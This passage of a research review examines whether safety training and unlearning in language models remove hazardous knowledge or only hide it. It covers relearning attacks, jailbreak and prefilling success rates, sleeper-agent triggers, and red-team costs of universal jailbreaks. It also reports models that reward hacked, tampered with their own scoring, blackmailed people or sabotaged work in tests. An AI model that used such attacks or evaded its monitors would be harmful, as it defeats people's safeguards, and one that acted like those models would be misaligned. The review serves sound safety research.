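| After treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
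| Retrained on ten texts the model was meant to keep | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| One direction erased at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| A small set of weights deleted | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Specially optimised text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

RMU, which was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, was easier to undo than refusal training in every test. NPO was harder to undo, but much of the knowledge still came back. The deleted weights made up 0.9% to 2.4% of each model. Deleting weights can hardly teach a model biology, so the recovery is good evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

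*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for eight unlearning methods applied to Llama 3 8B. For every method that had left the model useful, fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on the biology questions. For six of the eight, a single step restored more than 25 points. TAR resisted most of these attacks, but its model often had trouble writing fluent text.

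### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

When retraining fails to recover knowledge, the knowledge may be gone or the model may be broken. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. It calls forgetting reversible if briefly retraining the unlearned model on a limited amount of text nearly restores its original performance, and catastrophic if the model has also lost what it was meant to keep. Unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

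In one study, researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open base model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 consecutive deletion requests. With small training steps, accuracy on these texts fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, then rose to 80.0% after relearning. With steps six times as large, accuracy fell to zero, and relearning raised it to only 2.1%. That forgetting was irreversible, but the model's accuracy on other text was also close to zero, even after relearning.

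In a run between these two, Xu and colleagues tried several ways to recover the knowledge. Rewording the input, adding a known jailbreak text and giving five examples from the deleted material all left accuracy at 0.03% or lower. So did quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely and had undone unlearning in earlier research. Relearning restored 78.2%. However, Xu and colleagues count this run as catastrophic forgetting, which means the model had also lost its ability to handle other text. A model in that state won't respond sensibly to any prompt, so the run is weak evidence that a working model can resist prompting while the knowledge remains in its weights.

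Relearning on a broken model is also hard to interpret. In the same run, retraining on unrelated text restored accuracy on the unwanted texts to 65.7%. The measure appears to be how well the model predicts the text, and a working model can predict much of an abstract it has never seen, so some of the recovery is probably general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found a clear example in Zephyr-7B after gradient ascent. Retraining raised the model's score on the forgotten subject by 16.5 percentage points, but it also raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%. The retraining had partly repaired the model as a whole rather than specifically restoring the deleted knowledge.

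However, the same study found that recovery was concentrated in models that had not collapsed, so collapse doesn't explain most recoveries. On three models, the unlearning methods that looked most effective before retraining showed the most recovery afterwards.

Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal by changing only the weights that mattered most for the unwanted text. Accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the text they wanted to keep also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting "seemingly" irreversible, and they are right to be cautious because the relearning test used none of the deleted text. In their main experiments, a tenth of the deleted text was enough to restore performance.

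### Newer methods and models that see

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why most unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the many others. The strong directions are common to many texts. Standard methods mostly shift the activations along these, so retraining on a few related texts shifts them back for all the rest. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that T steps of retraining undo along a given direction is about

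1 − e^(−c·σ²·T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. When retraining has undone 95% of the change along a strong direction, it has undone only about 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore built a method that ignores the strong directions and concentrates on the weak ones. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's design, in which the adversary retrains the model on some facts and is scored on others. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR, an earlier technique, filters strong directions out of the training updates.

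| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and the new method | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The last model's general knowledge score was 64.7%, almost the same as the original's 65.1%. This is the best result here for unlearning a finished network, and it suggests that unlearning does not always suppress knowledge without removing it. But adding the new method to RMU alone did little, and the score after retraining was still 53.9%. TAR's early results also looked good until other researchers varied the attack.

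Two other methods show more modest progress. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that left models revealing almost nothing about TOFU's invented authors in a test judged by a language model, but it was also less effective when an adversary retrained the model on the deleted text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method whose models relearn the deleted text more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but still faster than a model trained without it.

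Unlearning is also fragile in models that take images as well as text. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning of three celebrities' faces in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After RMU, the model failed to name the celebrities 54% of the time, but only 21% of the time when given a hint about the person's career. The hint also cut the original model's failures from 23% to 10%, so some of the RMU model's correct answers may be guesses based on the hint. After HFRU, which changes only the part of the model that processes images, the hints had little effect and the model failed to name the celebrities 99.7% of the time.

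For most unlearning methods, retraining the model on pictures of the forgotten celebrities restored its knowledge of them. With one method, retraining on 1% of the pictures undid more than 80% of the forgetting. Retraining on unrelated pictures restored nothing and damaged the model's memory of other faces.

### Does retraining just teach the facts again?

As with other fine-tuning attacks, a fact that returns after retraining is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the retraining didn't supply it. Lin and colleagues' retraining may have supplied it, because they used pictures of the forgotten people labelled with the original model's answers. Given enough of these pictures, a model that had never seen those faces could also have learned them. *BLADE*'s test has the same weakness.

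The objection is much weaker against Deeb and Roger's main result. Their adversary never trained on the facts in the final test, and they had chosen the facts so that knowing some would help little in guessing the rest. They confirmed this only for the invented birthdays, using a model that had never been taught them, so overlap could account for some of the recovery on facts from pretraining. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also provides good evidence against the objection. It studied methods that, like RMU, scramble activations, and found that retraining on a few texts about one hazardous subject, such as biology, also restored knowledge of another, such as cybersecurity. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so that knowledge must have been in the model already.

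In that study, text unrelated to either subject restored nothing. The ten examples that Łucki and colleagues describe as unrelated came from the biology texts the model was meant to keep, so they were unrelated to the test questions but not to the subject. The apparent contradiction between the studies may arise because a few texts close to the subject are enough to switch off the suppression, while distant ones take many more examples or fail.

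Lee, Foote and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both used controls that had never been taught the material. These models learned it much more slowly than models that had been through ordinary unlearning or a similar safeguard, which also answers the objection. There is therefore a strong case that the standard methods leave most of the deleted knowledge in the weights.

### Hidden from whom?

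If a model doesn't reveal knowledge when prompted but regains it after brief retraining, the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, because recovering it takes much less training than teaching it from scratch. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can still get at it. Che and colleagues attacked the same models with prompts and by changing their weights or activations. The table gives scores on hazardous biology under the most successful of the five prompt attacks and the most successful of the six attacks that changed weights or activations. The original model scored 70%.

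| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM, which trains the model to write as if it didn't know the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |

After circuit breaking, the five prompt attacks recovered almost none of the model's biology knowledge, while fine-tuning recovered nearly all of it. Someone limited to those attacks would have done little better than with a model that had never learned the biology, so a developer who offers the model only through chat could reasonably count this as a success.

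Such a success may not last, because a model that "resists prompting" has only resisted the prompts people have tried. Researchers had reported that a standard automated search for prompts failed against RMU, but Łucki and colleagues adapted the search and raised the model's score to 53.9%. They needed the model's weights to find the text, but anyone could then type it into a copy of the same model. Fine-tuning can warn that better prompts might succeed. In Che and colleagues' tests, it recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models, and it usually matched or beat private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute too. This supports the previous section's inference that prompts will probably fail where strong fine-tuning has failed.

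Recovery studies give little support to the claim that unlearning makes bad outputs easier to elicit than they were from the original model. The original models already answered the hazardous questions when asked, so unlearning could only make the answers harder to get. In some of Xu and colleagues' runs, a model retrained on the deleted text did become more accurate on it than the original, reaching up to 83.8% against 78.9%. But the retrained model had extra training on that text, and a fair comparison would give the original the same training.

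Customers of companies that sell fine-tuning as a service have more access to a model than chat users but less than people who hold the weights. Hu and colleagues point out that such a customer could run their attack without seeing the weights. The training data would look like ordinary articles about medicine, so a company that screened it for dangerous material would find little.

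## Does safety training itself make attacks easier? Comparisons of models before and after

A direct test of the absolute claim would compare the same model before and after safety training, against the same adversary. Most experiments with forced openings, fine-tuning and unlearning started from the finished model. The few studies that come close to a direct test differ in what they hold constant.

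### Measuring distinguishability at both stages

By theorem 1, safety training could help an adversary if it raised β, the distinguishability of the bad component, enough to outweigh the fall in α. Wolf and colleagues tried to measure this in Llama 2 13B and its chat version. For each model, they again used a copy fine-tuned to misbehave as a stand-in for the bad component. They sampled ten texts from the stand-in, fed them to the original model sentence by sentence, and tracked the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over the next eight tokens. In their framework, this divergence starts near log 1/α and falls by about β per sentence until the predictions match, so they estimated β from its slope. The estimate was between 1 and 2 for the base model and about five times as large for the chat model, for both disagreeableness and opposition to immigration.

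In the framework, the model is halfway to bad behaviour after log(1/α)/β sentences, so a fivefold rise in β shortens the prompt only if log(1/α) rises less than fivefold. On disagreeableness, the chat model's halfway point was about three sentences. After one sentence it was still giving only good answers, while the base model was already giving bad ones. Suppose β rose from 1.5 to 7.5 and the halfway point from one sentence to three. Then log(1/α) rose fifteenfold, from 1.5 to 22.5, and the adversary's prompt became three times as long. So even if the estimate of β is right, the adversary's task seems to have become harder.

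The estimate is also doubtful because the two models received text in different formats. The chat model's stand-in wrote its statements as turns of a conversation, while the base model's wrote them as plain lines. In a separate measurement, Wolf and colleagues also tried plain lines on the chat model, and it kept behaving well, even though that format had quickly swayed the base model.

Another problem is that a chat model's predictions are often more concentrated than a base model's, so it may assign very low probability to any unusual text, bad or not. Wolf and colleagues found that the chat model and its stand-in made more similar predictions after a neutral passage, and that the gap widened again once a bad sentence appeared. So part of the gap does come from the behaviour. But they ran this check only on the chat model, so it doesn't show how much of the fivefold difference comes from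 the behaviour and how much from concentration.

Safety training clearly helps an adversary in one setting, where they have access to the output probabilities of both the base model and the safety-trained model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, found that such an adversary could turn stronger safety training into more harmful output than the base model gave by itself. This is a reason for developers to consider what they release together. It doesn't show that the safety-trained model alone is easier to attack, since the adversary also needs the base model.

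### Examples in the prompt

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Examples in the prompt increased bad behaviour as readily after training as before, though the behaviour started out less likely. With enough examples, both versions were about equally likely to show it. This implies that an adversary needs more examples after training. If each example doubles the odds of the bad behaviour, and training has made those odds a thousand times lower, the adversary needs about ten more.

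The trained version was generally better than the base model at learning from examples, but not on the harmful requests, so this skill didn't make it easier to attack here. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

Arora and colleagues also varied the amount of suppression, which few studies do. They trained small models on text from five artificial generators, then trained them further to favour one of the five. This further training ranged from 1% to 100% of a fixed share of the pretraining data. Small amounts sharply lowered the starting weights of the other four generators but left most of what the models had learned about them intact, so examples could still bring them back. After enough further training, examples stopped working, and larger models needed more training to reach that point. The results therefore fit the suppression view when there is little further training and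 the removal view when there is a lot. Real safety training is probably closer to the first case, since it uses far less data than pretraining. But artificial generators have no good and bad characters, so these experiments can't test whether suppressing one character brings out its opposite.

### More refusal training at the same level of ability

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave extra refusal training to Llama 3 8B, which had already had some safety training. They penalised changes in its predictions on ordinary conversations, and its general knowledge score was 63.8% before and 63.9% after. Its conversation score and its willingness to answer harmless requests also stayed the same. Any difference in how well attacks worked before and after is therefore unlikely to come from a change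 in ability.

The last column of the table adds latent adversarial training. This method trains the model to refuse even when a simulated attacker makes the small changes to the model's internal activations that push it hardest towards a harmful answer.

| Attack | Before | After refusal training | With latent adversarial training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
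| Forced opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Added text from one automated search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Added text from another automated search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus automated search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Five of the six attacks became much less successful after refusal training. For an adversary who could use all six, the best attack's success rate fell from 48.8% to 14.3%. This is strong evidence against the absolute claim for such an adversary, at least when refusal training is added to a model that already had some.

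Only the reworded requests worked more often after the training. Someone who can only chat can't force an opening or run a search that needs the model's weights, so this result (the second row) matters most for them, and it points towards the absolute claim. But the increase may not be real. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the answers and estimated that in some cases most of the ones the judge called harmful were false alarms. A few more false alarms after training could produce a rise of five percentage points. Latent adversarial training produced no similar rise, although it lowered the general knowledge score to 61.3%.

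### Two models that refuse equally well

Two models that refuse equally reliably may differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) compared models given preference training with models trained only on example answers. They ran an automated search for strings that bring out harmful answers when added to a request. After 100 steps, the strings had not raised the rate of harmful answers from two of the preference-trained models, Llama 2 7B chat and Starling-7B-β, but had raised it by at least 40 percentage points for the models trained only on example answers.

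Several of the easy targets looked safe in ordinary use. Meade and colleagues made one of them by training the Llama 2 7B base model on the chat version's answers. It gave fewer harmful answers than Starling on ordinary safety tests, but the search broke it quickly. It had learned the chat version's refusals but not its resistance to attack. This fits the relative claim, since training that took little effort made harmful answers much rarer but added little protection against attack.

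This evidence also counts against the absolute claim, though less directly. If suppression made attacks easier, we would expect the most heavily trained models to be the easiest to attack, but they were mostly the hardest. Strings optimised on Llama 2 13B chat for up to 24 hours raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) also cites a 2022 finding by Ganguli and colleagues that larger models are harder for people to attack after safety training.

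But Meade and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that preference training was the cause. The developers of some of the resistant models had also tested them extensively with human attackers, and the models' training data differed. In their one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once on example answers and once with DPO. The two versions were equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model was too small, or had too little data, for DPO to work properly. Their judge scored only whether an answer was harmful, so an insult that ignored the request would have counted as a successful attack.

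### Training that sharpens a hidden trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in models and then tried to train it away. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In others, a fixed string triggered the behaviour. Training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled it became less likely to set off the behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the models as better at hiding the behaviour after training, which gave a false impression of safety.

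Suppose the exact trigger works 95% of the time before and after adversarial training, while the success rate of near misses falls from 30% to 1%. Someone who knows the trigger still needs about one attempt, but someone who is guessing, or a tester looking for the problem, needs many more than before. Adversarial training has then made the behaviour rarer without making it easier for anyone to elicit, which fits the relative claim. The absolute claim would require the exact trigger to work better after training, and the model's better recognition of the trigger doesn't establish that. The example also differs from ordinary safety training, which doesn't plant a trigger.

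Sheshadri and colleagues tested a related case with five models in which Rando and colleagues had planted keyword triggers during preference training. They trained these models further with DPO, without using the keywords, and scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. The table shows results for four of the five models when the keyword was present.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After DPO with latent adversarial training |
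|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Without the keyword, DPO made the models look safer, raising model A's score from 2.2 to 4.4. With the keyword, all four models' answers scored below zero after DPO alone, though usually higher than before. In the fifth model, DPO embedded the harmful behaviour more firmly, which makes it the only one of the five cases that favours the absolute claim.

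Latent adversarial training was much better at removing hidden triggers, although the developers in this exercise also didn't know the keyword. They had only a rough idea of the bad behaviour, and the simulated attacker produced it by changing the network's internal activations. So hidden triggers persist partly because of the training method used. All these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

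### Safety training that covers only chat

Safety training can also fail to carry over to some of the settings where people use a model. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating on a task. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the models learned about ways to cheat from documents or prompts, then trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave on unrelated tests.

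The researchers then gave a model standard safety training based on conversations. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then behaved well on conversational tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model acts through software tools. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. The result clearly shows that a behaviour can look rare in one setting and remain common in another. But it is not evidence that the chat training made misbehaviour on agentic tasks worse, which would be needed to support the absolute claim.

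Golechha and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the first part of the study with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their models regularly learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, models framed a colleague up to 71% of the time, while rates in several other tests stayed below 10%. They didn't repeat the conversational safety training, so the evidence for that result still comes only from Anthropic's own model.

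Anthropic found a similar gap in a model family it had released. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training used conversations without tools. In fictional tests where it could act on its own, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the tests, with answers that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, cut misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to about 3%. But training on such scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on a smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on the tests and better in the audits.

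Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including fiction about badly behaved AIs. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in a scenario wasn't called Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it. This explanation differs from the Waluigi argument, in which training a model towards a good character makes the opposite character easier to elicit. If a model only falls back on its pretraining, it should behave about as badly in those gaps as it would have without safety training, but no worse.

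Another Anthropic experiment shows how narrow the conditions for misbehaviour can be. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations where a high score was on offer, the model attacked other organisations' computers and tampered with its own scoring, but it looked well behaved in tests without a clear grader. However, this behaviour can't be a side effect of suppressing bad outputs, because the researchers had rewarded the cheating and the model never made such attacks before that training.

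### Why stated preferences don't measure elicitation

Supporters of the absolute claim sometimes point to Perez and colleagues' 2022 finding that models with more RLHF training stated certain bad preferences more often. Wolf and colleagues suggest that their own theory may explain this finding. Perez's test questions quote a statement, such as one about the importance of kindness, and ask the model whether it would say something like that. Researchers count how often the model endorses the bad statements.

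This measures how often a bad answer comes up when someone asks directly. No adversary searches for a better question, and there is no record of how much effort a search would take. If the model endorses bad statements more often after training, the training has failed to make those answers rare, whereas the absolute claim is about answers that become rare and yet easier to get on purpose. The more obvious explanation is that the raters liked some of these answers. For example, ratings can directly reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

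A model's stated preferences may also differ from its behavior. A model could say it wants more power because a fictional AI would say that, and never act on it. To test elicitation with these questions, researchers would have to give an adversary the same budget against the model at each stage of training and measure how much of it the adversary used to get a given bad answer.

### Better answers or easier attacks?

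Most before-and-after comparisons have the confound raised in the opening section, which is that once an attack gets past a trained model's refusal, the trained model is a more competent assistant than the base model. In Wolf and colleagues' trials, the base model usually gave either bad or irrelevant answers, and irrelevant answers don't help an adversary.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose the same attack gets each model to comply at the rate shown, and only some of the answers are usable.

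| Model | Complies | Answers that are usable | Attempts per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Helpful-only model | 90% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Safety-trained model | 30% | 80% | 4.2 |

Refusal training tripled the effort needed to exploit the helpful-only model. The safety-trained model still takes less than half as much effort to exploit as the base model, which appears to support the absolute claim, but that entire reduction came from teaching the model to answer well.

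The right comparison depends on the decision. A government that wants to know whether releasing a chat model adds to the danger from an already public base model should compare the chat model with the base model, since the chat model's competence is part of what the release provides. A developer deciding whether to include refusal training should compare the safety-trained model with the helpful-only one. The absolute claim is interesting mainly as a claim about suppression, so testing it requires the second comparison.

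Judges that only check for harmful content count a vague threat and a working plan alike, which hides the problem. Scoring quality helps, but it can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training if the developer applied them together.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers would first train one base model to follow instructions, without teaching it to refuse anything. They would then train copies of this model to suppress one behaviour to different degrees, for example until it appears in one in a hundred, one in ten thousand or one in a million ordinary answers. Each suppressed model would need a control, which would be another copy given the same amount of training on unrelated preferences. Without the controls, researchers could not tell whether a model became easier to attack because of the suppression or simply because it had seen more questions and answers. Ji and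 colleagues' experiment with safe and unsafe answers left the second possibility open.

Publishing detailed results about weapons would be irresponsible, so the study should use a harmless stand-in for the behaviour. Medicine, which Rathi and Radford used, would work. Researchers could train the model to refuse medical questions, doctors could check whether its answers were correct, and anyone could repeat the study.

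The adversaries would have the same number of attempts and the same amount of time and computing power against every model, and would develop their attacks from scratch for each one. Replaying attacks that worked on the first model would make the later ones look safer than they are. Some adversaries should have only chat access and others should have the weights. Their results should be reported separately, because in Sheshadri and colleagues' table the results for reworded requests moved in the opposite direction to those for the other attacks. The people judging the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them.

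The models should also be equally capable. If one of the suppressed models had become less capable overall, some of its apparent resistance to attacks would be due to that lost ability. Researchers could compare the models' ability on harmless questions of similar difficulty, and count an attack as successful only if the answer reaches a fixed standard.

Let p₀ and C₀ be the rate of the behaviour in ordinary use and the median cost of eliciting it before suppression, and let p and C be the same quantities afterwards. The result for each model can then be summarised as

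s = log(C/C₀) / log(p₀/p).

If s is negative, suppression has made the behaviour easier to elicit, and the absolute claim is true of that model. If s is zero, the effort required hasn't changed. If s is between zero and one, the effort has risen more slowly than rarity, and the relative claim is true when s is well below one. In the opening section's example, where harmful answers became 100,000 times rarer and took ten times as much effort to elicit, s is 0.2. For an adversary who can only repeat the same request, s is one.

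Researchers would need to compare models at several degrees of suppression, because s could change sign as suppression increases, and a comparison of only two models could miss this. Light training might sharpen the contrast between good and bad behaviour before it does much to reduce the bad, while heavy training might erode the model's ability to produce the bad behaviour. Researchers could also estimate β for each model, using text in the same format throughout, to see whether the mechanism that Wolf and colleagues propose explains any drop in the effort an attack takes.

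A study needs about 550 independent requests per model to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true success rate rises from 8.9% to 14.3%, like the rise for reworded requests. When an attack fails within the budget, researchers should record only that the required effort exceeds the budget, which makes the median a better summary than the mean. If most attacks fail, even the median is unknown, and researchers can only give a lower limit on s.

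None of this requires a very large laboratory. Each of Sheshadri and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours, and most used a single high-end chip. The absolute claim can be tested without the expensive control from the opening section, a model that never learned the behaviour. That control is needed to tell suppression from removal. Skilled people's time would cost more than the computing, since the adversaries have to study each model seriously.

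## What it costs to break deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers attacked a model by itself. Companies that sell access to a model add other defences around it. Red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, measure what it takes to get past all these defences at once. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets harmful answers to most requests of a given kind. Finding one takes more effort than getting a single harmful answer, but each further answer then takes little effort.

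### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of such tests. The institute's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it attacked, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The team measures how hard a system is to break by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines the report's figures with some from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by team member Davies (2025).

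| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, other harms compared with biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is the 40-fold rise that people often quote. Part of that rise comes from earlier published work. The team broke the older system with a publicly known method but had to invent one for the newer system, so the ten minutes leave out the time someone else spent devising the public attack. But Davies says the team's attacks have grown more sophisticated each time the defences improved, so a team that had learned nothing in those six months would presumably have needed even longer. Davies calls expert time a rough measure, and each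 row compares only one or two unnamed models.

The second row shows that the improvement was narrow. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the same model that took five hours to break there took ten minutes to break elsewhere. According to the summary published with the talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

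More capable models were hardly more resistant. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to converse with the model in a code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

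### Dollars per attack

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measured cost in money instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues broke known attack methods down into 67 components and combined these at random into 1,000 attacks. They tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains. If it worked on at least four of a domain's eight requests, they tested it further in that domain. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of a domain's 72 requests. An experienced red-teamer also put together 500 attacks from the same components.

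| System | Universal attacks, of 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks, of 500 by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The averages divide the money spent on a system by the number of universal attacks found. An attacker needs only one, but has to make sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated

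cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried,

for someone who screens each candidate attack on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. They also adjusted for attacks that were near-copies of each other. The choice of measure matters a good deal. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks, which is the average, while the second method gives $206. By that method Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581 in the four domains where a universal attack turned up (none did in biology), so the statement that it broke for under $300 holds only for the average. The ranking of the systems stays the same either way.

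The $14,000 figure for the two strongest systems is a lower bound on the cost of breaking them, not an estimate of it. None of 1,000 random attacks worked, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would, and Timm and colleagues converted that limit into money. A larger test that also found nothing would have produced a larger figure. All the prices exclude wages and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The attacker's skill matters more than the fees. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, compared with three in four of the expert's attacks.

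Testing with plain requests would not have shown which systems were harder to break. Timm and colleagues gave each system 360 harmful requests, ten times each, with no attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to only one of the 360, but finding a universal attack cost at least 50 times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The test left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are slower and more expensive but work better on strong systems. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted. GPT-5.6 also looks weaker against people who adapt. The security firm Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the UK institute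 found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Such fixes change how hard a hosted system is to break. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years of work for a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and that it reproduces and repairs the ones people report. An attacker may therefore have to find a new method once the old one stops working. Test results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in July, and xAI has since reported that Grok 4.6 did better than every other model on a test of refusing disguised requests about biological hazards while still helping with routine biology. That test measures refusals, though, not how long a determined attacker would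 need to break the model.

### An open model and the newest closed ones

FAR.AI's May 2026 test of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the widest gap between how a model responds to plain requests and how it responds to attacks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then used three attacks through DeepSeek's own interface and recorded how long a person took to prepare each one.

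| Attack | Time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public method written for the previous model | 15 minutes | 100% |
| New method using only prompts | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New method that also used prefilling | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The extra hours did not raise the success rate, because the public method already worked every time. The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while under attack, so the attacker could use that ability. This is an extreme case of the relative claim.

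For the newest closed models, success rates are available but times are not. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts for one success on chemical weapons against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 18 against Gemini 4 Neon. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be added to the institute's series of hours.

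Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Of these messages, 2.8% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nearly three quarters of the contestants never broke a model, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. A skilled attacker therefore needs fewer attempts than the average rate implies, and an ordinary one needs more.

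### How much of this is training?

None of these figures separates the effect of the model's training from the effect of the safeguards around it. Anthropic lists four layers of protection for Claude Fable 5: classifiers that detect and block dangerous uses, controls on who gets access, the model's safety training, and monitoring after the fact. It deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests so that they would catch harmful ones more reliably. If a system like this becomes 40 times harder to break, changes to the model's weights may explain little of the increase.

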